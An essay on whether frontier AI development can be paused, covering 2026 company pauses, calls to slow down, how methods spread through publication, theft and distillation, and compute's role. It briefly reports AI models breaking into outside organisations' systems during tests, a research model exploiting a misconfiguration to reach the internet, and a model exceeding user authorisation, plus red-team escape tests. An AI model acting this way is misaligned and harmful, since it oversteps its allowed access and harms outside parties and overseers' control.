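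OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted that smaller training runs and tests continued in the meantime. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. The company wrote that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and that monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored.

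Anthropic also stopped some work that summer. On 31 August, it disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. A month earlier, it had revealed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured tests. Competition continued throughout, and by early September both companies had released new flagship models.

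OpenAI attached no condition about rivals to its August pause, but this is not a direct counterexample to the premise, because the companies were responding to a different kind of danger from the one in the payoff tables. When a company's agents attack other businesses, the company faces lawsuits, investigations and nervous customers, whether or not anyone else pauses. In the prisoner's dilemma table above, a private loss of more than 3 points for continuing would make stopping the better choice every time. That loss shrinks once the company has repaired its systems, so the company restarts.

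OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, pointed to competitive pressure in the briefing that announced the pause. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) quotes him on the urgency of preparing for "the same kind of development happening outside of OpenAI".

### Amodei's call to slow down

In September, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities, though he did not ask for a halt. His reasons were that AI systems were beginning to help build their successors and that the Hugging Face attack showed what more capable agents might do. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he thought that even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk,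 if companies used the time for safety work.

Amodei's plan had three steps, and Anthropic committed to taking only the first on its own. Anthropic would give independent evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they could check its training as well as its finished models. The second step requires companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and Amodei wrote that parts of this would be legally difficult without government support. The third, coordination with authoritarian governments, requires states to be able to check each other's compliance. He also insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies.

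Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and promised that OpenAI would take in evaluators too. A company in an assurance game would behave this way, matching a rival's restraint once it saw some. The promise was also easy to match, because an evaluator who observes a training run doesn't slow it down. Elon Musk endorsed the essay, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he expected research to continue at the same speed, though companies might withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding a model protects people from its misuse but does much less to restrain capability research, since the developer can still use the model to build the next one.

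In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto names Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as another supporter of a slowdown. He also reports that President Trump rejected the idea, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI. Trump was describing the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which the prize outweighs any shared danger, while the company heads were describing something closer to an assurance game.

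Amodei's proposal to slow the AI race may not have been sincere. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that when Amodei made it, Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A general slowdown would help preserve a leader's position. But Karpf also argued that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation changes what is profitable, and that governments should set the pace instead of the companies.

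Amodei holds that competition can also improve safety, in what he calls a "race to the top". *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a critical commentary on his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), quotes his example. When recruits join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in that practice. The commentary accepts that this happens but objects that Anthropic's presence at the frontier also induces others to race towards superintelligence, and that a company could set the same example from second place. Amodei's account is first-hand, but it also defends his own company's strategy, so it is weak evidence about which effect is larger.

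### The September pause and the November releases

OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again about a week after Amodei's essay, because one of its research models had used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. It tested its repairs by having teams of AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that reinforcement learning and internal use of the frontier models resumed on 1 October. OpenAI announced this only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), so for three weeks a rival relying on public statements would have thought the pause was still in force.

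OpenAI also gave up a product it had planned to release in October, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported in late September that the company had shelved the model because in internal tests it did not reliably stay within what users had authorised. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirms that the company held the model back to meet its safety standards. This was a bigger sacrifice than an eleven-day pause, because customers and investors could see that a flagship was missing.

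Its competitors released several new models that autumn. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.2 from Anthropic on 9 November, Gemini 4 Carbon from Google a day later and Qwen4-Max from Alibaba on 16 November. OpenAI followed on 17 November with GPT-6.2 Astra, about seven weeks after news that it had shelved the previous version. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the new model "Critical" for hacking. It was also OpenAI's first public model rated "High" for its ability to speed up AI development. Anthropic's release came less than two months after its chief executive called for slower progress, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* described the release as a "resounding response" in the race.

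The pauses did OpenAI little visible harm. In Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points higher than GPT-6 Astra and ranked behind only Fable 5.2. This doesn't show how much further OpenAI would have got without pausing, but a developer at the frontier can evidently lose a few weeks and stay there. The largest rewards also remain unclaimed. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead its capabilities index. A company that believes it will be first to meet that standard has as much reason to continue as it had before the summer.

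These episodes disprove the claim that competition leaves a developer no room to stop. OpenAI stopped work on its best models twice in three months, without waiting for other developers to do the same. But the argument requires only that enough developers keep going, and the episodes are much weaker evidence against that. The training pauses lasted weeks, followed failures in the companies' own systems, and ended once the companies had fixed them. The evidence would be stronger if a leading developer stopped for many months over a danger common to all developers and let a rival pass it. Anthropic's revised policy suggests that it does not intend to do this.

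Competition still left OpenAI room to change how it develops models. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. It accepts that these rules slow its releases, and it has kept them while its rivals put out new models.

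## How AI methods spread between developers

A developer that slows down loses less if its rivals cannot quickly copy what it has already built. People who call AI research unstoppable assume that rivals can, because know-how spreads from those who have it first. The strength of their argument depends on the lag, which is the time between a capability's first appearance and its appearance at a follower. If the lag is two weeks, a dangerous capability built by one developer will soon be available to the others, whereas a lag of five years would give the few organisations at the frontier a long time to agree on rules.

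Copying also gives the leaders some influence over everyone else. If followers rely on the leaders' methods and models, a pause by the leaders will slow them too, though less if they could have made the same discoveries themselves.

### How know-how gets out

Publication conveys the most detail for the least effort. A paper describes a method, usually with experiments that show which parts matter, and published code lets readers run it. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind almost every current language model, making it available to all of Google's competitors.

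Leading American developers have since become much less open. OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, design, training data and training method, citing both competition and safety. A year later Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his essay *Situational Awareness* that nearly all frontier progress in algorithms now happened inside companies, and that the leading ones had stopped publishing it. DeepSeek and some other Chinese companies still describe their methods at length in public papers, which American developers can read.

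Open weights reveal less about methods than a good paper does, but they give other developers a finished model. The file shows much of the network's design but doesn't include the training data or the record of failed experiments, which would help those developers build the next model.

Some know-how spreads by word of mouth. Researchers from rival companies meet at conferences and parties, and hearing that an approach was a waste of time may save someone months of work. People also take what they know with them when they change employers.

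A follower can also reconstruct a method after learning little more than that it works. Suppose a problem has ten plausible approaches, each costing $10 million to test, and only one works. A developer that tries them in random order will spend an average of $55 million to find it. A follower that can tell from the finished product that the answer is among three of the ten will spend an average of $20 million. Without the example, it might not have funded the search at all. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners broke soon after Roger Bannister did in 1954. But sometimes the second developer was already close to the discovery and would have made it anyway, and the dates of the two discoveries alone can't show which happened.

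Theft can involve a model's weights or the methods behind them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report for the American research organisation RAND, cites a 2025 US indictment of a Chinese national. Prosecutors say the person uploaded technical secrets from a large American technology company and left to start a new company. Attackers may not need to break in, since researchers have recovered a small part of the weights of some OpenAI models just by querying them as customers do.

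Distillation, the remaining channel, has become the most disputed of them all.

### Four cases of catching up

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, but released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, a schedule it called staged release. On 22 August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently finished master's degrees at Brown University, put their own 1.5-billion-parameter version online. They used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, and neither had worked on language models before.

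Gokaslan and Cohen got most of what they needed to replicate GPT-2 from OpenAI's paper, which described the network and the source of the training text, web pages that Reddit users had linked to and approved of. They adapted code that other researchers had published for a similar model, collected the web pages themselves and chose training settings that OpenAI had not disclosed. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had trained his own version that June and decided not to release it, but his decision made no difference once somebody else released one. Staged release kept a model of this size from the public for about six months. This is a weak test of secrecy because OpenAI withheld the weights but published the method.

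OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, was too expensive for students to copy. OpenAI described it in May 2020, again without releasing the weights. It had 175 billion parameters and took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Leahy and others founded a volunteer group, EleutherAI, to reproduce it, but by February 2022 they had reached only 20 billion parameters because they could not get enough chips. Huawei's PanGu-α, from April 2021, was larger than GPT-3 but was trained on too little text to match it.

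In May 2022, two years after OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, Meta released OPT-175B, a model it described as comparable to GPT-3. Meta trained it on 992 Nvidia A100 chips for about two months, which would cost roughly $3 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip per hour. OpenAI's paper had not explained how to keep a thousand chips working together for that long, so Meta's engineers had to learn how themselves. They published their logbook, which records at least 35 manual restarts caused by hardware failures. Later developers could read about these problems before starting their own runs.

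The best-equipped followers were less than two years behind GPT-3. DeepMind trained Gopher, a larger model, in the last two months of 2020 but did not announce it until December 2021. A follower that keeps its work secret can have a capability long before outsiders know about it.

A group of academics came fairly close to matching AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, without a paper to work from. DeepMind presented its results in late 2020 but did not publish the full method until 15 July 2021, the same day the academics published their own system, RoseTTAFold. They had known some features of AlphaFold 2's design, including that it went directly from a set of related protein sequences to a finished structure. They did not know the detailed layout of the network, what errors DeepMind had trained it to minimise, or its new training techniques.

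Epoch AI compares the two systems on the proteins from the 2020 competition that made AlphaFold 2 famous. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on average for matching the true structure, compared with about 90% for AlphaFold 2. The academics trained it for four weeks on 64 chips, which would cost around $130,000 at $3 per chip per hour. Seven months and a modest budget were enough to build a useful system, but not to match the accuracy that made DeepMind's result remarkable.

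The most recent case began in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, the first "reasoning" model, which writes out many intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI disclosed that it had trained o1 by reinforcement learning and that the model improved when it had longer to work on a problem. It hid the full reasoning from users and did not publish the full training method. Four months later, in January 2025, DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, with its weights and a detailed paper.

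DeepSeek had to discover which rewards would produce this behaviour, and a fairly simple method worked. Its researchers gave the model mathematical and programming problems whose answers a computer could check, and rewarded it mainly for getting them right. They also reported that two more elaborate methods had failed, which saved other developers from trying them. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for V3, the model on which it built R1, at $5.6 million. As Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, that figure excludes earlier research and experiments, and analysts estimate that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware.

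Other developers may have been much faster than DeepSeek. Anson Ho of Epoch AI has heard, only by word of mouth, that Anthropic reproduced the idea behind o1 within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. He suspects that OpenAI had finished o1 some time before announcing it, which would make the real lag longer.

These four cases support the premise that know-how spreads, but people remember them because the followers succeeded or came close. In each, the leader had also shown the result to the public and disclosed at least the general approach, so the cases don't show how long a follower would take to match a capability that its inventor kept entirely secret.

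### How far behind followers are now

Several organisations now measure the lag regularly, mostly for open-weight models, because anyone can test them. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that, since January, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. It used its capabilities index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) into one number.

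The index gives each model a capability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and slope *s*. The model's expected score on the benchmark is 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*s*(*C* − *D*))). A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise above that point. Epoch AI's statisticians choose the values that best fit all the scores they have, so two models' capability numbers can be compared even if the models didn't take exactly the same tests.

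Researchers measure a follower's lag by finding when a leading model first scored at least as high. yaroslavvb (2026) does this in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, using the index published by Artificial Analysis. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 51 in June 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model in June scored 60.

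The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking ability. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two newer results from more specialised tests, one using photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture.

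| Who measured it | What they tested | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AISI, most of 2025 | Hacking | 6–10 months |
| AISI, models of 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Visual and spatial reasoning | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

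There is no clear trend. The general gap widened slightly while AISI's gap in hacking narrowed. AISI and Epoch AI use different tests, so Epoch AI's later figure for hacking does not mean that the gap has grown again. The newsletter *Interconnects* puts the lag on Epoch AI's index at roughly three to seven months since R1. It warns that such measurements test every model in the same simple software, not in the coding tools that developers train their models to use.

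Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that the leading companies would pull far ahead of everyone else unless their secrets leaked, because they had stopped publishing. The lag has instead remained stable, with followers staying within months of the leaders. The secrets may have leaked, or followers may have rediscovered them or learned from the leaders' models, but we can't tell which from the lag alone.

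Release dates can make followers look closer than they are. In February 2026, Z.ai released GLM-5 within a week of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and people on social media called GLM-5 a cut-price alternative, according to Fast Company Middle East's *New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately*. The article says nobody was suggesting Z.ai had copied Opus, and a week would have been far too short to do it. Epoch AI also rates GLM-5 lower, at 146.6 compared with 155.3 for Opus 4.6, which is a larger difference than the average gap between open and closed models.

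A model can also keep up in one field but not in another. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 did very well on the coding tests that Moonshot published in July 2026. *The Decoder* reported that when AISI and its American counterpart tested the model's hacking ability, it beat the other open-weight models but was well behind the leading American models. Followers can practise for public benchmarks, so tests they have not seen may be a better guide.

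### Why the next catch-up may take longer

All these lags measure how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level, but someone deciding whether to build or release a new capability needs a forecast of how soon others will have it.

Suppose the leader stands at 160 on an index and gains 16 points a year, while a follower stands at 152. The leader passed 152 half a year ago, so the backward-looking lag is six months. The forward-looking lag is the time the follower will need to reach 160, which depends on its own speed. It is eight months if the follower gains 12 points a year, four months at 24 points, and twelve months at 8 points. For a gap of *G* points, the backward-looking lag is *G* divided by the leader's yearly gain, and the forward-looking lag is *G* divided by the follower's.

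Progress comes in jumps, so the time a follower needs to reach the leader's current level can differ from its reported lag. The average gap in Epoch AI's study was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI took eight and a half months to make that improvement. A follower progressing at the same speed would need just as long, although the reported lag is four months.

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous writer scaling01 (2026) estimated both the backward-looking and forward-looking lags of Chinese models for July 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3, then the leading Chinese model, was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind American models with similar scores. If the trend for Chinese models continued, they would reach the estimated level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2027, eleven months after its April 2026 release. Moonshot's own trend gave a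 lag of about eight and a half months. These are one person's extrapolations, based partly on estimated scores, but the forward-looking lag was around twice the backward-looking one.

Published lags also include only the capabilities that followers have already matched. Those that are unusually hard to copy are left out until somebody copies them, so the average overrepresents the easy ones. Lags are also usually measured from a model's public release, which makes them look too short when the leader had the model earlier. scaling01 notes that Anthropic's employees had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the company announced it. A follower that keeps its own model secret can make the lag look too long, as DeepMind did with Gopher.

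### Learning from a rival's outputs

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Researchers first defined distillation as training a smaller "student" model to reproduce all the probabilities of a "teacher" model, which contain more information than the one token the teacher produces. Outsiders usually can't see those probabilities. Companies now accuse each other of a simpler method, in which a developer trains its model on a rival model's answers to many questions.

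DeepSeek showed how well distillation can work when it released R1. The company trained several of Alibaba's smaller Qwen2.5 models on about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens. Epoch AI collects the models' scores on competition mathematics problems (AIME and MATH) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
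| Distilled Qwen, largest | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, smallest | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

"Active" parameters are those a model uses for any one token. R1 has many more parameters in total, so the largest student does about as much calculation per token as its teacher but has far less room to store knowledge. This student kept 97% of R1's score on MATH and 87% on GPQA. The smallest student still solved most of the MATH problems, but it scored only about a third as high as R1 on AIME. On GPQA, where each question has four possible answers, it did little better than guessing. Distillation seems to transfer methods for solving familiar kinds of problems more easily than knowledge or the ability to solve the hardest problems.

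The Qwen models had also undergone extensive pre-training before DeepSeek began distillation. A follower therefore needs a good base model, and distillation cannot supply everything else. Nathan Lambert, who writes *Interconnects*, points out that reasoning across many kinds of task usually requires large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts. Epoch AI says that distilled models may do well on particular benchmarks but worse elsewhere.

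In 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training on the outputs of its Claude models. MiniMax allegedly had at least 10 million exchanges with Claude. If each contained around 10,000 tokens, as Lambert suggests, that would be 100 billion tokens, or 25 times as many as DeepSeek used on the Qwen models. He thinks that much data could noticeably improve a model's post-training. OpenAI made a similar allegation against DeepSeek in a memo to American lawmakers. Google has complained that somebody sent its Gemini model more than 100,000 prompts to find out how it works, according to Fast Company Middle East.

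The accusers compete with the companies they accuse. Even if every allegation is true, the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much the models improved. scaling01 found that Chinese models had been improving faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since sometime between August and October 2025, and considered distillation a possible reason. But the writer also thought that catching up may be easier than leading, and that the index tests skills any company can train for. Epoch AI has heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on data from DeepSeek's models.

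Developers can make distillation harder by closing suspicious accounts, by hiding a model's reasoning as OpenAI did with o1, or by selling their best models only to selected customers. Shayne Longpre, an AI policy researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Fast Company Middle East that competitors will inevitably try to extract the best features of each new model. That seems right for any model sold openly. But followers who depend on distillation cannot use it to overtake the developers whose models they copy, and they have nothing new to distil until a leader builds a better model and lets them use it.

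### Whether secrecy could close the channels

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues examined what it would take to protect "algorithmic insights", by which they mean the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems significantly better. A company can keep a model's weights on a few guarded servers, but insights are in code, documents, chat messages and people's heads, and they may be very small. For example, the main idea of the transformer is to let each word in a text draw directly on all the others, instead of processing the words one after another as was usual. One specialist could explain that to another in a casual conversation, and a competent team could work out much of the rest.

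A complicated training system with tens of thousands of lines of code is harder to steal because there is more of it. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues find no strong connection between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend. They list 44 ways an attacker could obtain an insight, and the experts they consulted worried most about those that involve people, including bribery, romantic relationships, planted job candidates, and friendly conversations in which researchers do not realise that somebody is questioning them. Researchers are used to talking about their work and may not know which details their employer considers secret.

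The RAND report describes five levels of security, each designed to defeat a stronger attacker. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with $1,000 and several days | Software that detects intrusions on important devices |
| 2 | A professional with $10,000 and several weeks | Encrypted devices; sharing research only with teams that need it |
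| 3 | Ten professionals with $1 million and several months, or a disloyal employee | Formal compartments with codewords; monitoring of staff behaviour; no personal devices |
| 4 | 100 specialists with $10 million and a year, backed by a state | Separate encryption keys for each compartment; shielded rooms; rules on travel and social media |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists with up to $1 billion and several years, backed by a leading state | Physically separate sites; security clearances; no remote work; possibly living quarters on site |

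The fifth level has a more modest aim than the others. Its designers say only that one could plausibly claim it would stop most such attacks.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with an imaginary researcher who chooses training data. She needs to know how well a new training recipe works with different kinds of data. At a company with no special precautions, she asks a colleague, who pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At level 2, her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary. At level 5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe, so she sends her request through administrators who may not see technical content. Two researchers at a separate site write a summary, a security officer reviews it, and staff carry it to her on a storage device, with two people required to be present.

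Questions that took minutes to answer now require a formal procedure, and research on large models involves many of them. People in the most sensitive compartments could not work in two at once, although the report acknowledges that AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. Most experts from intelligence agencies thought advanced physical protection was essential against states, but some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that it justified its cost. Only one of the 20 workshop participants listed AI research as an area of expertise, so the group knew more about attackers than about how much research the highest security levels would prevent.

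Aschenbrenner was more hopeful about secrecy. He thought that only dozens of people at a company need the details of a given breakthrough, and he noted that trading firms keep their secrets even though some employees say they could give away their firm's advantage in an hour's conversation. He accepted that strict security might slow a company by, say, 10%, and that a company would not choose this while its rivals went without, but he argued that the country would gain if every American company did it. One weakness of the comparison with trading firms is that they can use their methods without showing them to anybody, whereas AI companies earn money by letting customers use the result.

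Security of this kind could therefore restrict talk and theft, and companies already decide what to publish. But other developers could still use distillation and reconstruction as long as companies sell access to their models. The security also has to work at every company that has the insight, since a single leak can spread it.

Even when secrecy works, leading developers lose the improvements that outsiders would have made to their published methods, and outsiders cannot check their claims about safety. The highest level of secrecy would also take years to prepare, because it needs special buildings, staff with security clearances and probably the government's help. Insights can stay valuable for anywhere from weeks to years. If a company starts building such a site only after making a discovery, its rivals will probably make the same discovery before the site opens.

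## What followers can build with less computing power

A follower that learns everything a leader knows still has to train its model on its own chips. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as two Chinese rivals, MiniMax and Z.ai, combined. If good methods could make up for this gap, many developers would soon be able to reach the frontier as know-how spreads. Otherwise, whoever controls the supply of chips has more influence over AI research than people who call it unstoppable usually acknowledge.

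### How much of a model's performance comes from compute

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the effect of compute from the effect of methods. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, along with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. They estimated each model's training compute by multiplying its parameters by its training tokens and then by six. Then they fitted this equation:

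ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)) = *β*₀ + *β* log₁₀ *c* + *δ* + *ν* + *ε*

Here *y* is the model's score, corrected for lucky guesses, and *c* is its training compute. The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score, which is 0 at 50% and has no upper limit, so it can keep rising steadily with compute even as the score approaches 100%. On the right, *β*₀ is a constant and *β* is the amount that a tenfold increase in compute adds. Release dates are divided into three periods, and *δ* is the same for all models released in the same period, so it measures progress that developers share. *ν* is the same for all models from one developer and measures the "secret sauce" of the title, which could be private methods, better data or better engineering. *ε* is the remainder, which is specific to each model.

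The estimate of *β* is 0.79, so a developer whose model scores 50% could expect about 69% with ten times the compute and the same methods. With the same compute and developer, models from the last period had log-odds about 0.69 higher than models from the first. To get the same improvement from compute alone, a developer would have needed 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5 times as much. The midpoints of the two periods are roughly 20 months apart, so shared progress had the same effect as multiplying compute by between three and four each year.

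Mertens and colleagues then compared the best model from the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best from the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Among models from major developers, they also compared the first to score at least 15% with the smallest to do so later.

| | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Smallest model above 15%: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | About 5,000 times more | 50 times less |
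| Score | 30% to 85% | 17% to 18% |
| Log-odds from compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Log-odds from shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Log-odds from the developer's own methods | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Log-odds particular to the model | −1.3 | 0.0 |

By this method, compute accounts for 77% of Llama 2's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's, which the paper summarises as 80–90% at the frontier. Methods matter far more for the small models, where they made up for a 50-fold cut in compute, or nearly 8,000-fold with small developers included. Across all 809 models, differences in compute explain only 32% of the variation in scores, and compute, release date and developer together leave nearly half of it unexplained. A skilled developer can therefore build a moderately good model with far less compute, but still needs a great many chips to build the best one.

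The 5,000-fold figure depends on an outside website's guess that GPT-4.5's training used about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is eight times the compute of Grok 4's training run, the largest on Epoch AI's list. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without such guesses, which made DeepSeek-V3 the best late model and reduced the growth in compute to about 80-fold. Compute still contributed the most, but only about twice as much as shared progress, down from four times.

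The 7.5-fold figure is also uncertain. Applying the same formula to the paper's separate results for major developers puts shared progress at about twofold across all their models and about 50-fold among the larger half. A single test might mislead too, although compute explained a similar share at the frontier, 73–75%, on a set of difficult mathematics problems.

A more serious limit is that the data stop in March 2025 and exclude reasoning models, for which the researchers could not measure the compute used while answering. When they added ten such models, frontier progress depended less on training compute, though compute remained the largest factor. Anson Ho of Epoch AI has since observed that capabilities improved over a year in which training compute grew little. However, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) finds that the best performance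 developers achieve after post-training still rises consistently with pre-training compute. A limit on compute would probably slow the frontier considerably, but the 88% figure is too old to use for estimating by how much.

### Making up for a tenfold gap

In April 2026 Epoch AI asked whether a developer with a tenth of its rivals' compute could compete by inventing better methods, copying theirs or distilling their models. Each of these narrows the gap only if it helps that developer more than its rivals. If a new method halves the compute everybody needs, each rival still has ten times the compute it needs to match that developer.

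Scarcity gives poorer developers a reason to invent methods that use less compute, as DeepSeek has done. Their training runs are also far less expensive, so they can take risks that a richer rival would avoid. But researchers need compute to test their ideas, and the richest companies can run the most experiments. These companies can also pay more. Junior researchers earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek. Google and OpenAI, which have plenty of compute, developed modern language models built on the transformer, the laws that relate performance to scale, and reasoning models. Epoch AI concludes that richer companies may have the advantage in inventing new methods.

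Copying helps both sides, since the leaders also read the papers and study the open models of rivals with less computing power. But copying takes time. A follower that understood a new model's methods on the day of its release might still need three months to train a model of its own, and the leader would keep working in the meantime. MiniMax and Z.ai use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests that they still have to do a lot of their own research despite copying.

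Distillation is the most promising of the three because it does favour the follower, but there is little evidence of how much it reduces the computing power needed. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of similar size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only part of the method, so its own contribution may be less than sixfold. OpenAI's smaller "mini" models are another clue. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini in only about 56% of comparisons, even though the smaller model probably has several times fewer parameters. But mini models do much worse on some tests, especially those that require a lot of factual knowledge.

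Epoch AI tentatively concludes that developers with a tenth of the compute "probably can't fully" make up the difference. It guesses that distillation narrows the gap by a factor of several. If that factor were three, for example, a tenfold disadvantage would shrink to about 3.3-fold.

DeepSeek's R1 fits this answer poorly. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and its speculative figure for OpenAI's o1 is 4 × 10²⁵. If both estimates are right, DeepSeek came close to o1 on some benchmarks with a tenth of the compute, four months after o1's release. Reasoning was an unusually large improvement in method, and Epoch AI says another that large could overturn its conclusion. It also admits that it has little evidence, and says that a developer who wants only one narrow skill can cut compute by far more than a factor of ten. That exception matters for safety because a model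 can be dangerous without being good at everything.

### How quickly old capabilities become cheaper

A follower that can't compete at the frontier may still reach its earlier level. Catch-up algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach an existing capability. If that compute fell threefold a year, matching a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year later and 10²⁵ a year after that. Despite its name, catch-up algorithmic progress includes savings from better data and distillation. It can be faster than progress at the frontier, where developers have no stronger model to distil.

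Published estimates of how fast compute requirements fall range from about 3 to 60 times a year. The lowest comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which gathered more than 200 results showing how well models trained between 2012 and 2023 predicted the words in two standard collections of text. It found that the compute needed for a given accuracy halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold fall each year. This estimate covers only pre-training and excludes any gains from post-training.

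*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) measures capability with an early version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. It assumes that a model's capability equals a constant times the logarithm of its training compute, plus a term for the quality of its methods and data. It estimates the constant by comparing models within the same family, which differ mainly in size. Given that constant, the growth of the quality term implies that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. However, the estimate of the constant uses only twelve models, all from Meta's Llama families, and other methods using the same collection of benchmarks gave rates of tenfold and twentyfold.

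The highest figures come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which uses models from 2023 to 2025 and Artificial Analysis' index. For each level on the index, the analysis picks out the models that reached it with less training compute than any before them and draws a line through them, the slope of which is the rate of progress at that level. The median across levels is 16-fold a year, and an average weighted toward levels with better data is about 60-fold.

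| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute | Stated range | Models from | Post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 1.5–64× | 2012–2023 | Excluded |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | 2–50× | Up to 2025 | Partly included |
| MIRI, median | 16× | 2–200× | 2023–2025 | Included |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60× | 2–200× | 2023–2025 | Included |

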